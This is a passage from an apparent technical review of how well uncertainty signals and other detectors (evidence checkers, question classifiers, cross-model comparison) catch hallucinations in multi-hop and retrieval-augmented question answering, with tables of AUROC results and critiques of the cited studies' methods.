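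| Average on-track confidence in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Share of first errors with a drop of 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Share of comparable correct steps with such a drop | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Llama's confidence dropped about twice as often at errors as at correct steps, but more than nine in ten errors occurred without a drop. When Theron compared steps at the same position in different solutions, the AUROC for distinguishing steps before the first error from later ones was between 0.500 and 0.561.

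Lowering a model's stated confidence in a wrong step helped it reach the right answer. Theron changed the stated confidence at the first wrong step to either 10% or 95% and had the model continue. Models reached the right answer more often with 10% than with 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. Placing the same 10% after a correct step made models abandon sound reasoning and lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. Lowering confidence is therefore useful only at wrong steps, and these models' own confidence did not show which steps were wrong.

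The experiment used mathematics and fairly small models that were not trained to reason at length, and it measured only stated confidence. Token probabilities may give a better warning. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) measures token entropy at the positions where four open models typically make mistakes, using 100 examples from each of seven reasoning tasks. Average entropy was consistently higher when the model's prediction at those positions was wrong. Measuring uncertainty at the right token may therefore catch an error that is no longer detectable a sentence later. But the researchers already knew which positions to examine, while a detector has to find them among all the other uncertain tokens.

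*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) cites earlier work in which models remained highly confident in later steps despite early errors, which inflated their overall confidence. The paper proposes keeping a running record of uncertainty and passing it from each step to the next, giving more weight to steps related in meaning. This would preserve uncertainty about the founder of Versus, but only if the model's output showed some uncertainty when it named her.

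### Replacing the answer to the first hop

The worked example assumes that the model is equally confident after a right and a wrong first hop. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this. They took two-hop chains from MuSiQue, kept both questions the same, and gave Llama 3.1 8B one of three answers to the first hop: the true one, a wrong one similar to it, or a wrong one far from it in meaning. GPT-5.1 wrote the wrong answers, which had to be the same type of thing as the true one and could not lead to the right final answer.

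Llama then answered the second hop, and the researchers measured the probability of that answer under two prompts. One contained the first question, its supplied answer, and then the second question. The other contained only the second question, with the supplied answer filled in. In the Versus example, the shorter prompt might ask why Donatella Versace died. Both prompts name the same person, so they differ in whether they include the earlier reasoning.

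Including the earlier reasoning made the same second answer more probable in 63.7% of 1,042 chains from 404 questions. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.30, which multiplies a typical token's probability by about 1.35. The rise did not differ reliably between true and far first answers. It also had almost no correlation (0.023) with how improbable the first answer was under the model, so unlikely first answers raised the model's confidence in the second answer about as much as likely ones did.

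The overall rise is weak evidence because Llama produced each second answer under the longer prompt, so the answer was bound to be fairly probable under that prompt. Scoring it under a different prompt would tend to give a lower probability even if neither prompt made the model more confident in general. A fairer test would also generate answers under the shorter prompt and score them under the longer one. This problem affects true and false first answers alike, so it does not explain why the rise was similar for both.

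The experiment also measured only the change in confidence between prompts, so it does not show that the model was as confident after a false first answer as after a true one. The model may have less information about the wrong person, which would make its second step less certain. There is some evidence that uncertainty persists across steps in chains that models write themselves. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation between the uncertainties of adjacent hops, which barely changed when they controlled for the hops' position and length. Part of this correlation, however, arises because some questions are harder throughout. The constant 0.95 in the worked example is therefore a simplification, and in practice the confidence of the last step probably still reflects some of the earlier uncertainty.

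### How missing documents can reverse the signal

Supplied documents affect the probability of every token the model then writes, so a claim that contradicts them should be improbable. But if the documents do not contain the answer, the model may give one it learned in training, and an answer it learned well will have a high probability even though the documents do not support it.

In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) tested both situations. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the retrieved passages did not support it, even if it was true.

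The researchers first planted errors by having a model write short answers with one unsupported change, such as a different date, an added detail or an invented link between two facts. They matched these with supported answers of similar length so that a detector couldn't succeed just by counting words. They then computed the perplexity of each answer, given the question and passages. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 across four models and two datasets, HotpotQA and the single-hop SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages.

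They then let the models answer normally, with different numbers of retrieved passages. The table gives the AUROC of perplexity and, in brackets, how many of the 100 answers were unsupported.

| Passages | Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 (71) | 0.200 (93) | Not listed |
| 2 | 0.754 (30) | 0.757 (43) | 0.634 (42) |
| 3 | 0.790 (32) | 0.759 (43) | 0.663 (34) |
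| 4 | 0.825 (26) | 0.827 (48) | 0.620 (33) |

An AUROC of 0.285 is worse than guessing. It means that in about 71% of pairs of one supported and one unsupported answer, the model was more confident in the unsupported one. A rule to search when perplexity is high would have sent the wrong questions to the search engine.

Ansari and Agrahari found two recurring patterns among these failures. In one, the passage lacked the decisive fact, so the model filled in a plausible answer from memory. In the other, the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage did not support. Both kinds of text are easy for a model to predict. A supported answer may be harder to predict if it copies an unfamiliar name or number from the passage, although the study did not test this explanation.

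Multi-hop questions make the first pattern likely. If a HotpotQA question needs two paragraphs, one passage cannot support the whole answer, so this study would count the answer as unsupported even if the model supplied the other hop correctly from memory. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect confidence in true answers. But a missing second hop cannot fully explain the reversal, because it also occurred on SQuAD, where one passage can be enough.

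The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma with one passage runs from 0.180 to 0.400, and with two passages from 0.644 to 0.852. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For Qwen with one passage, only seven answers were supported, and the interval runs from 0.069 to 0.398. The one-passage results also come from a separate run, so the table does not follow the same answers as passages were added. Ansari and Agrahari highlighted these two combinations because they were prone to reversal, so the results probably overstate what happens with a typical model and dataset.

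Repeating the one-passage test with five random samples supported the general pattern that perplexity works worse where more answers are unsupported (rank correlation −0.805). AUROC does not automatically fall when errors become more common, so the errors themselves were probably different. Where most answers are unsupported, many may come from the model's memory, while elsewhere more may be slips that conflict with the passage. Adding passages does not always help, because they can also add distractors, and Llama's AUROC barely changed between two passages and four.

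The strong results with planted errors may not carry over to errors that models make on their own. On 875 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked unsupported claims, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584. One reason may be that perplexity measured how surprising each answer was to a model other than the one that wrote it.

### Documents that mislead

A retrieved passage can also contain a false answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible errors. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times without documents, 15 with the original passages and 15 with the altered ones. In a separate call, GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer matched the reference.

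The researchers looked at questions that a model mostly got right from memory but mostly got wrong when given the altered passages. Uncertainty stayed low or fell for all three models, although the conflict between memory and document should have raised it. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3 12B. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B was asked who the US president was and answered "Joe Biden". When given the false statement that Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, it answered with that name instead, and the raw score of its top token rose from 30.6 to 45.3.

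Raw scores are the numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues computed uncertainty directly from them. For the K tokens with the highest scores aₖ,

uncertainty = K ÷ Σ (aₖ + 1)

This uncertainty measure is lower when the scores are higher. It can differ from token entropy because adding the same amount to every score would lower it without changing any probability. The published comparison averages only the lowest uncertainty values in each answer, which come from the tokens the model was surest of, so a doubtful name elsewhere in the answer would not affect the average. The results are reported as curves, without an AUROC, so they do not show how many of these errors a detector would miss. They do show that a conflict between the model's memory and a document can occur without raising this kind of signal.

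An answer that repeats a false passage would not count as a hallucination under Ansari and Agrahari's label. A user therefore cannot tell from low perplexity whether a confident answer is true, supported by the documents, or both.

Multi-hop search systems use one passage to write the next query, so a single false passage can misdirect every later search.

Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states and tested them on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics. On TriviaQA, their main probe had an AUROC of 0.765 to 0.818, compared with 0.774 to 0.806 for average log-probability. None of the tests included misleading passages, so they do not show whether a probe would detect that a document had misled the model.

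### Does one confirmed fact make confident errors more common?

A search system usually resolves one hop at a time, so it often has only part of the evidence. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, claims that this state is particularly dangerous. The paper argues that one confirmed fact commits the model to a line of reasoning, and the model then fills in the remaining hops from memory with greater confidence. If that were true, systems such as FLARE would be most easily misled just after their first useful search.

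In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 160 three-hop MuSiQue questions, given five retrieved passages and the correct answers to zero, one, two or three of the hops. The headline figure rose from 0.613 with no added answers to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three. Lathkar presents this as causal proof that adding one fact makes confident wrong answers more common.

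The figure is an AUROC for how well confidence predicts a label, not a measure of how often the model was confidently wrong. A value above 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher on questions with that label. Both the confidence measure and the label also differ somewhat from those needed to support the claim.

The confidence score was higher when an answer contained fewer hedging phrases, such as "I believe", and more names. It measures how assured the answer sounds and how specific it is, without using token probabilities or a confidence stated by the model. An additional fact can raise the score simply by giving the model another name to mention.

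The label recorded whether a second retrieval system, which searched a network of facts extracted from the passages, got a higher F1 score than ordinary retrieval. A question could therefore have the label even if the ordinary answer was partly right, and lack it if both systems were completely wrong. Of the 160 questions, 99 had the label. Lathkar treats the answers to the other 61 as correct, but reports an average F1 of 0.195 for ordinary retrieval across all 160, so at most 31 answers can have been fully right.

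The labels also stayed based on the model's original answers as it received more facts. If one fact turned a wrong answer into a right one, higher confidence would be justified, but the experiment would count it as an increase in confident error. With three facts, the prompt contained the answer to the last hop, which is the answer to the whole question. There would then be little reason to expect confidence to match the original labels, so we can learn little from a fall towards 0.5 about how models reason with partial evidence.

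Lathkar's significance tests support the claim that 0.613 and 0.656 are both above chance (0.5), but they do not test whether 0.656 is higher than 0.613. With groups of 99 and 61, the standard error of each figure is about 0.045, roughly the size of the 0.043 rise. Using the same questions in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, but the two estimates would need a correlation of nearly 0.9 for the rise to be significant.

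The rise also depends on how confidence is measured. Lathkar rescored the same answers with a measure that also considers answer length, signs of difficulty with the question and whether the answer mentions the names in the question. The table compares the two measures and includes tests with other models and without retrieved passages.

| | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
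| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hedging and names | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fuller measure | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hedging and names | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fuller measure | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hedging and names | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hedging and names, no passages | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |

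The first added fact raised the figure in two of the six rows and lowered it in four. With Sonnet and the original measure, the figure also fell from 0.682 to 0.676 on two-hop questions and from 0.672 to 0.649 on four-hop questions. Lathkar explains the differences with a rule that the figure rises once the model knows a third of the hops, rounded down. That rule predicts a rise after one fact on four-hop questions, but the figure did not rise.

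Two further tests were also unfavourable. On 200 new three-hop questions without added facts, the figure was 0.531, not significantly above chance. It was 0.702 on the original questions under the fuller measure. Lathkar attributes the drop to shorter reference answers, which make the labels less reliable. In a test of repeated searching with GPT-4o, the figure fell from 0.575 before the first additional search to 0.557 after it, although the theory predicted a rise.

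The most favourable additional evidence comes from sampling. Lathkar had GPT-4o answer each question three times and measured how much the answers agreed. One fact raised agreement by 0.027 on the labelled questions and 0.003 on the rest. The larger increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and the answers may have agreed more because more were right.

On these 160 questions, Sonnet's assured wording was a poor reason to trust ordinary retrieval, but the experiment does not establish that one correct fact makes confident errors more common. Under the fuller measure, one fact raised Sonnet's average confidence by 0.022 on questions with the label and 0.024 on those without it. Both increases were small and about the same size. Zhang and colleagues likewise found similar rises after true and false first hops. Testing the claim about confident errors would require checking every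 answer again after each fact and counting the wrong ones given with high confidence.

### What recalibration can repair

In the worked example, the last step always has a probability of 0.95 and the chain is right 57% of the time. Recalibration on answers whose correctness is known would replace 0.95 with 0.57. This would lower the expected calibration error from 0.38 to zero, but every chain would still get the same score, so the AUROC would stay at 0.5. Separating the right chains from the wrong ones requires other information, such as the uncertainty at the first hop.

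Ansari and Agrahari compared two ways to recalibrate perplexity. The baseline was Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts a score into a probability. The other was a logistic regression that combined perplexity with the mean and lowest token probabilities and the distance in meaning between the answer and the passages. On the planted errors, the regression lowered the average expected calibration error from 0.072 to 0.035 and the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.150.

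The combined score was better calibrated than perplexity alone but ranked answers hardly any better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91 compared with 0.81 to 0.91. At thresholds where at least 95% of alarms were correct, the combined score typically caught 30% of the planted errors, while perplexity caught 37%.

These calibration results do not cover answers based on a single passage, where the ranking reversed. A curve fitted to the planted errors would assign a low risk of hallucination to answers with low perplexity. With Gemma and one HotpotQA passage, however, low perplexity went with higher risk, so the curve would give precise-looking but wrong estimates. Platt scaling fitted to labelled one-passage answers could reverse the ranking, giving Gemma an AUROC of about 0.715. But the same correction would make the score worse at detecting hallucinations once the system retrieved a second passage.

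A multi-hop system moves between these conditions within a single question, so it needs a different correction at each stage, as Chhikara's results also suggested. The right correction depends on whether the passages cover the current hop, which the number of passages indicates only roughly. The distance in meaning between the answer and the passages was the strongest feature in the two combinations where perplexity reversed. That feature compares the answer with the evidence, as the detectors in the next section do, and does not depend on the model's own uncertainty.

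## How do uncertainty signals compare with other hallucination detectors?

Some hallucination detectors use information other than the model's own uncertainty. They compare the model's reasoning with documents, estimate how hard the question is, or ask a second model. Detectors that check documents look for unsupported claims, while most tests of uncertainty signals count false answers. Scores are therefore comparable only within one experiment, where the models, questions and labels match.

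### Checking each step against documents

An evidence checker tests whether a passage entails a claim. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check to every reasoning step of a model that searches as it reasons, and sorts errors into three types, each with its own remedy.

| Error type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim: the evidence conflicts with the step | The model writes that Donatella founded Versus, but the passage names Gianni | Retract the claim |
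| Irrelevant evidence: the passages are about something else | A search for Gianni's death returns Donatella's biography | Search again with a different query |
| Missing bridge: the passages are relevant but do not establish the claim | The passage describes Gianni's career but not his death | Search for the missing fact |

StepGap processes each step in up to five stages. GPT-4.1 mini performs the first three, and a small entailment classifier performs the other two.

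1. GPT-4.1 mini checks whether the step concerns the right person or thing and the right relation. If not, the step counts as a contradicted claim.
2. If the step says that the answer cannot be determined, GPT-4.1 mini checks this against the evidence. Giving up wrongly also counts as a contradicted claim.
3. GPT-4.1 mini checks that the passages are about the right entity and copies out a supporting quote. Passages about a different entity are irrelevant evidence.
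4. The classifier compares the quote with the claim. The step passes if the quote entails it, counts as a contradicted claim if the quote contradicts it, and is a missing bridge otherwise.
5. If the latest passages contain no quote for the final answer, the classifier tries passages from earlier steps. If none of them entails the answer, the error is irrelevant evidence.

In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a model was asked whether Heinrich Gerhard Kuhn and Elfie Pertramer came from the same country. Both were German, but the retrieved text called Kuhn a British physicist, so the model concluded that they came from different countries. StepGap accepted the individual facts but flagged the conclusion as a missing bridge, because a British physicist need not have come from Britain. Token probabilities might well miss this error, since a model that copies "British" from a passage is likely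 to assign the word a high probability.

To test StepGap, Ji and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B answer 82 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Human annotators judged whether the retrieved evidence supported each of 181 steps, and found errors in more than half. The labels identify unsupported steps, not false answers. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of faulty steps caught. The figures for sound steps are calculated from the published precision and recall.

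| | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGap | 73% | 40% | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini at every stage | 71% | 43% | 70.1 |
| GPT-5 mini at every stage | 88% | 88% | 69.2 |
| MiniCheck, an earlier evidence checker | 72% | 62% | 67.3 |

StepGap raised fewer false alarms than MiniCheck, but its advantage over GPT-4.1 mini alone could be due to chance. F1 is a poor measure here because flagging all 181 steps would score about 73, slightly more than StepGap.

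StepGap cannot replace a detector of wrong answers, because it flagged at least one step in 12 of the 13 chains with right answers, as well as in 56 of the 69 with wrong answers. Ji and colleagues interpret the 12 as correct answers that the evidence did not fully support. Some probably were, but others may be false alarms. If StepGap flags each sound step with an independent 40% probability, it would flag about two thirds of completely sound chains of average length.

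In six of the 13 errors StepGap missed, the evidence was less specific than the claim, such as a year where the question needed a full date. Comparison questions often caused false alarms because the classifier looks at one passage at a time, while the conclusion depends on two. StepGap also passes an intermediate step if it finds a relevant passage but no quote to test, so it can miss an unsupported bridge entity.

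The StepGap experiment included no uncertainty signal, so it does not show whether StepGap finds more unsupported steps than token entropy would. Uncertainty can detect some unsupported claims. For example, perplexity detected errors that Ansari and Agrahari planted. In ChainUQ, which provides the closest evidence on multi-hop questions, checking each step against the documents worked barely better than probes that read only hidden states.

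The three error types can also guide training. Ji and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for supported steps and for the right remedy after an error. Its average exact match on the three datasets was 35.4%, compared with 32.1% when they rewarded only correct final answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same rewards lowered the average from 28.1% to 25.4%.

### Predicting difficulty from the question

A system can also estimate, before the model writes anything, whether a question needs a search. In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to sort questions into three classes: answer from memory, search once, or search repeatedly. To label the training questions, they tried all three strategies on each one and chose the simplest that gave the right answer. If none did, they used "search once" for questions from single-hop datasets and "search repeatedly" for those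 from multi-hop datasets.

The classifier chose the right class 54.5% of the time. It correctly classified about two thirds of the questions in each of the two search classes, but only 31% of those the model could answer from memory. It may therefore have learned to recognise what multi-hop questions look like more than to predict which questions the model can answer. Some of the labels come directly from the dataset, which makes this more likely.

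The table gives the F1 of the answers and the average number of searches for FLAN-T5-XL, an older model with 3 billion parameters.

| F1 / searches | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search once | 22.8 / 1.0 | 46.2 / 1.0 | 47.9 / 1.0 |
| Always search repeatedly | 31.9 / 3.6 | 56.5 / 5.5 | 58.9 / 4.2 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 31.8 / 3.2 | 53.8 / 3.6 | 49.8 / 2.6 |
| Perfect classifier | 38.5 / 2.0 | 64.0 / 1.6 | 62.3 / 1.0 |

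On 2WikiMultihopQA, Adaptive-RAG lost most of the benefit of repeated searching. It did better on a mix of easy and hard questions. Across multi-hop datasets and three single-hop ones, GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 50.9 with either method, but Adaptive-RAG took less than half the time.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested Adaptive-RAG, which estimates how many searches a question needs, with Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC for detecting false answers was close to that of mean token entropy on two of the three multi-hop datasets, but far lower on the single-hop TriviaQA (0.49 against 0.72). Its answers were right 45.4% of the time on 2WikiMultihopQA, 41.4% on HotpotQA and 14.0% on MuSiQue, in each case within two points of DRAGIN, which runs its checks during the answer.

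Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tried to decide whether to search without using the answering model. Small classifiers made the decision from 27 features in seven groups, including how many facts a database holds about each entity in the question, how many people view the entity's Wikipedia page, and whether the question asks for a comparison or a count. However, one group uses a language model's stated knowledge of each entity, collected in advance, and another measures the relevance of passages that the system has already retrieved.

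The next table gives the share of answers that contained the reference answer, again with Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions per dataset. The middle rows show whichever feature group or uncertainty measure did best on each dataset.

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search once | 37.4% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Best single uncertainty measure | 38.4% | 41.4% | 10.6% |
| Best single feature group | 38.4% | 41.0% | 10.6% |
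| All features together | 37.0% | 39.2% | 12.2% |

Marina and colleagues conclude that their features outperform uncertainty on complex questions. This conclusion rests mainly on their 12.2% result on MuSiQue, which is eight more correct answers than the best uncertainty measure. The same combination of features did worse on the other two datasets, and it retrieved passages for every question, so it saved no searches. The experiment measured answer accuracy and did not test how well the features detect errors.

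Question features have another weakness on multi-hop questions, which often don't name the bridge entity. If a question names Versus but not Gianni Versace, the popularity of Versus is weak evidence of how well a model knows him. Like semantic entropy, a score based only on the question stays the same whichever answer the model gives.

### Asking in another language or asking another model

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, more samples from it will not help. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, designed Rowen to find such errors by changing the language or the model:

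1. ChatGPT reasons through the question and gives an answer.
2. It rephrases the question in six ways and answers each version in English.
3. It translates the six versions into Chinese and answers them again.
4. It judges whether each English answer agrees with its Chinese counterpart. The share that agree is the language score.
5. A second model, Qwen-Max, answers the six English versions, which gives a similar model score.
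6. Rowen adds the two scores, with a weight on the model score. If the total is below a threshold, it searches the web and ChatGPT corrects its answer.

The method relies on models learning different facts in different languages. If a model learned from English text that Donatella founded Versus and from Chinese text that Gianni did, its answers in the two languages will differ, but they will match if it learned the same mistake in both.

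Ding and colleagues compared methods for triggering a search on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several facts, and counted false answers as hallucinations. ChatGPT got 61.4% right without searching. Accuracy was 75.6% when Rowen triggered the search, 72.0% with mean token entropy, and 69.5% with the best version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers from one model. Rowen also triggered searches least often, for 20% of questions.

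This was not a fair test of ChatGPT's own uncertainty, because the entropy came from a much smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The triggers may also have been tested on different questions. Ding and colleagues say they used 500 questions, but some of the competing scores, such as 71.5%, are impossible with that number, while Rowen's 75.6% is possible.

In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' test, the three versions of Rowen had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.51 on the multi-hop datasets, well below mean token entropy. Reversing Rowen's ranking would give at most 0.59. Ding and colleagues had avoided Llama models for the language check because of their weaker Chinese, so the use of Llama 3.1 8B may partly explain the low scores. But the version that compared models instead of languages did no better.

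Rowen also uses a lot of computation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues counted 32 to 80 model calls for each multi-hop question, while Ding and colleagues counted 4 to 8. The higher count seems more realistic, because answering six versions of the question in two languages and comparing every pair takes more than 20 calls unless the system combines requests.

A detector can also use a second model without having it write its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives a second model the question and the first model's answer, then measures how improbable that answer is under the second model, which takes one pass. In detecting false answers, this method had a higher AUROC than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 model pairs on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that are not multi-hop chains.

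### Combining uncertainty with other evidence

Entropy can be high even when a model has just read the right fact. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *INTRYGUE* by measuring whether the model copied from the documents. They use induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. When an induction head has nothing to copy, most of its attention goes to an uninformative token, such as a punctuation mark. The sink rate measures how strongly attention from the answer concentrates on one such token, so a high sink rate suggests that the model did not copy.

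INTRYGUE multiplies the two signals:

score = combined sink rate of the main induction heads × combined token entropy of the answer

The "combined" score multiplies entropy by sink rate. It uses the average of each for short answers, and the highest entropy and lowest sink rate for long ones. For example, two answers might both have an entropy of 0.8. If the model copied one from a passage and its sink rate is 0.2, it scores 0.16, while an answer that wasn't copied and has a sink rate of 0.7 scores 0.56.

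Bazarova and colleagues tested the score on question answering and summarisation, counting an answer as a hallucination if the supplied text did not support it. The table shows AUROCs for the version of the score designed for long answers, averaged over three models. MS MARCO contains web search questions, and CoQA contains conversations about a passage.

| | MS MARCO | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sink rate alone | 0.72 | 0.61 |
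| Maximum token entropy alone | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The combination was better than either part, but on MS MARCO the sink rate accounted for most of its performance. On CoQA, the version for short answers averaged 0.80 across six models and length-normalised token entropy averaged 0.79, so the gain over a well-chosen entropy score can be very small.

Bazarova and colleagues suggest that entropy is a weak detector when a model has documents because copying activates neurons that make the model less confident. However, they also report that switching those neurons off increased entropy, while this explanation predicts a decrease.

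None of their datasets is multi-hop. The sink rate covers the whole answer, so an answer that copies one hop and invents the next may get a misleadingly low score. A correct answer to a comparison question could get a misleadingly high one, because its conclusion may not appear in any passage.

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, a method for models that reason at length. RACE combines uncertainty about the answer with disagreement between reasoning chains. In one HotpotQA example, a small DeepSeek model had to name the headquarters of a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of its four answers were New York, which was wrong. That agreement looks like confidence, but the reasoning chains disagreed about which company it was, with one naming Smith Barney and another linking Smith to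 the advertising firm Ogilvy.

RACE takes one main response and five samples. A helper model with 8 billion parameters shortens each long chain to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds four numbers with equal weight:

- the probability that the sampled chains contradict each step of the main one, with more weight on steps that matter to the answer
- the entropy of the sampled answers, computed with SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that also considers how similar the answers in each group are
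- the helper model's uncertainty about the sampled answers after it has read the main chain
- the share of names in the original reasoning that the shortened chain leaves out, as a sign of speculation

The next table gives average AUROCs on HotpotQA for five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The labels came from a larger Qwen model, which judged whether each answer was false.

| | AUROC |
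|---|---|
| RACE | 0.790 |
| Contradictions between chains alone | 0.773 |
| SINdex | 0.756 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.706 |
| P(True) | 0.564 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.543 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.523 |

Comparing the reasoning chains was the most useful part of RACE. Removing this comparison lowered the AUROC to 0.764, while removing answer entropy lowered it only to 0.780. The chains had to be shortened first, since a simple comparison of the full reasoning scored 0.619.

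The gap between RACE and standard semantic entropy exaggerates the benefit of looking at the reasoning, because SINdex, which like semantic entropy examines only answers, scored just 0.034 below RACE. Semantic entropy did much better on Qwen2.5 14B, an ordinary model prompted to write out its steps, scoring 0.769 compared with 0.772 for SINdex and 0.799 for RACE.

### What each detector needs

| Detector | Access | Extra computation | Label in the tests above |
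|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Both kinds |
| StepGap | Written steps and retrieved documents | Up to five checks per step | Unsupported step |
| Adaptive-RAG | The question | One pass through a small classifier | False answer |
| Rowen | Text only | 32 to 80 model calls per multi-hop question | False answer |
| Second model's surprise | The answer, and token probabilities from the second model | One pass through the second model | False answer |
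| INTRYGUE | Attention weights, token probabilities and documents | Very little | Unsupported answer |
| RACE | Written reasoning | Five more responses and an 8-billion-parameter helper | False answer |

INTRYGUE and probes trained on hidden states require a model with published weights. The other methods can work with closed services, although token entropy needs a service that returns probabilities and RACE needs one that shows the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran RACE on DeepSeek-R1 through its public interface. On HotpotQA, RACE had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.754 for SINdex.

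When a computer generates several samples together, the time needed grows more slowly than the number of samples. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, RACE took 49% longer than generating a single response, and SINdex took 41% longer. StepGap's checks cost about 6 cents per 200 steps. Ji and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate these checks without a paid service, but its F1 was only 62.6.

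### Which detector can catch which error?

| Error | The model's own uncertainty | Evidence checker | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing fact that the model knows it lacks | Usually | Only if there are documents | Often |
| A firm false belief | Rarely | If the documents contradict it | If it does not share the belief |
| A wrong bridge entity | When the model names it, if it is unsure | If the documents cover that hop | If it names a different one |
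| A false document | Unreliably | No | If it has not relied on the same document |
| A right answer from a wrong chain | Only if the method scores individual steps | Often | Only if the method compares steps |

Uncertainty signals work best when the model lacks a fact and is uncertain about it, because they can work without documents. An evidence checker cannot test anything until a search returns passages. If the model responds that it cannot answer and the passages do not help, StepGap correctly raises no alarm.

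Hallucinations are much harder to detect from a model's own uncertainty when the model is confident in them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that in 39% to 99% of hallucinated cases, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning, so their semantic entropy was zero. Token probabilities were often still weakly informative in these cases. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) considers only answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among samples barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Entropy at the last layer did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732 respectively.

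Stronger models do not necessarily show more uncertainty. In a small test on 48 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7's repeated answers were more consistent than those of two smaller Claude models, with an average agreement of 94%. Its most common answer was right only 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus was the worst calibrated of the three.

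Another model can help if it has learned something different. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When one model's samples agreed with each other, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. Combining this disagreement with the model's own uncertainty ranked answers better than using that uncertainty alone. Models trained on much the same text may still agree on a false answer, and then only outside evidence can expose the error.

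When the model gets a bridge entity wrong, which step a detector checks matters as much as its method. Once the model has named Donatella as the founder, its later steps about her can pass an evidence check and have low uncertainty. In that chain, the error is detectable only at the step where the model named her, either from high token entropy or from a conflict with the passage on Versus. RACE has another chance to detect it because it samples other chains starting from the question, and some of them may name Gianni.

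Evidence checkers compare an answer with a document, so they can't catch an error that comes from the document itself. If a web page wrongly credits Donatella with founding Versus, StepGap will accept the claim. Bazarova and colleagues warn that INTRYGUE will report low uncertainty when a model faithfully copies a false passage. The model's own uncertainty may also stay low, as Zhou and colleagues found. A second model that reads the same page may copy the same mistake. The remedy is to check the answer against a separate source or against what the second model answers without the page.

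A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning counts as an error only if the user needs the reasoning to be sound. Ji and colleagues give an example from MuSiQue that asks where the designer of the Peter and Paul Fortress died. The retrieved passage says that the fortress is in St Petersburg and that Domenico Trezzini designed it. "St Petersburg" is the correct answer, but the passage does not say where Trezzini died, and StepGap classed the step as a missing bridge. Confidence in the final answer does not reveal this gap. Scoring each fact separately can help, as Ishii and colleagues showed with confidence in individual triplets. RACE may also detect chains that disagree but reach the same answer. However, under Wang and colleagues' labeling, flagging a correct answer would count as a mistake, so RACE's AUROC does not measure how often it finds these errors.
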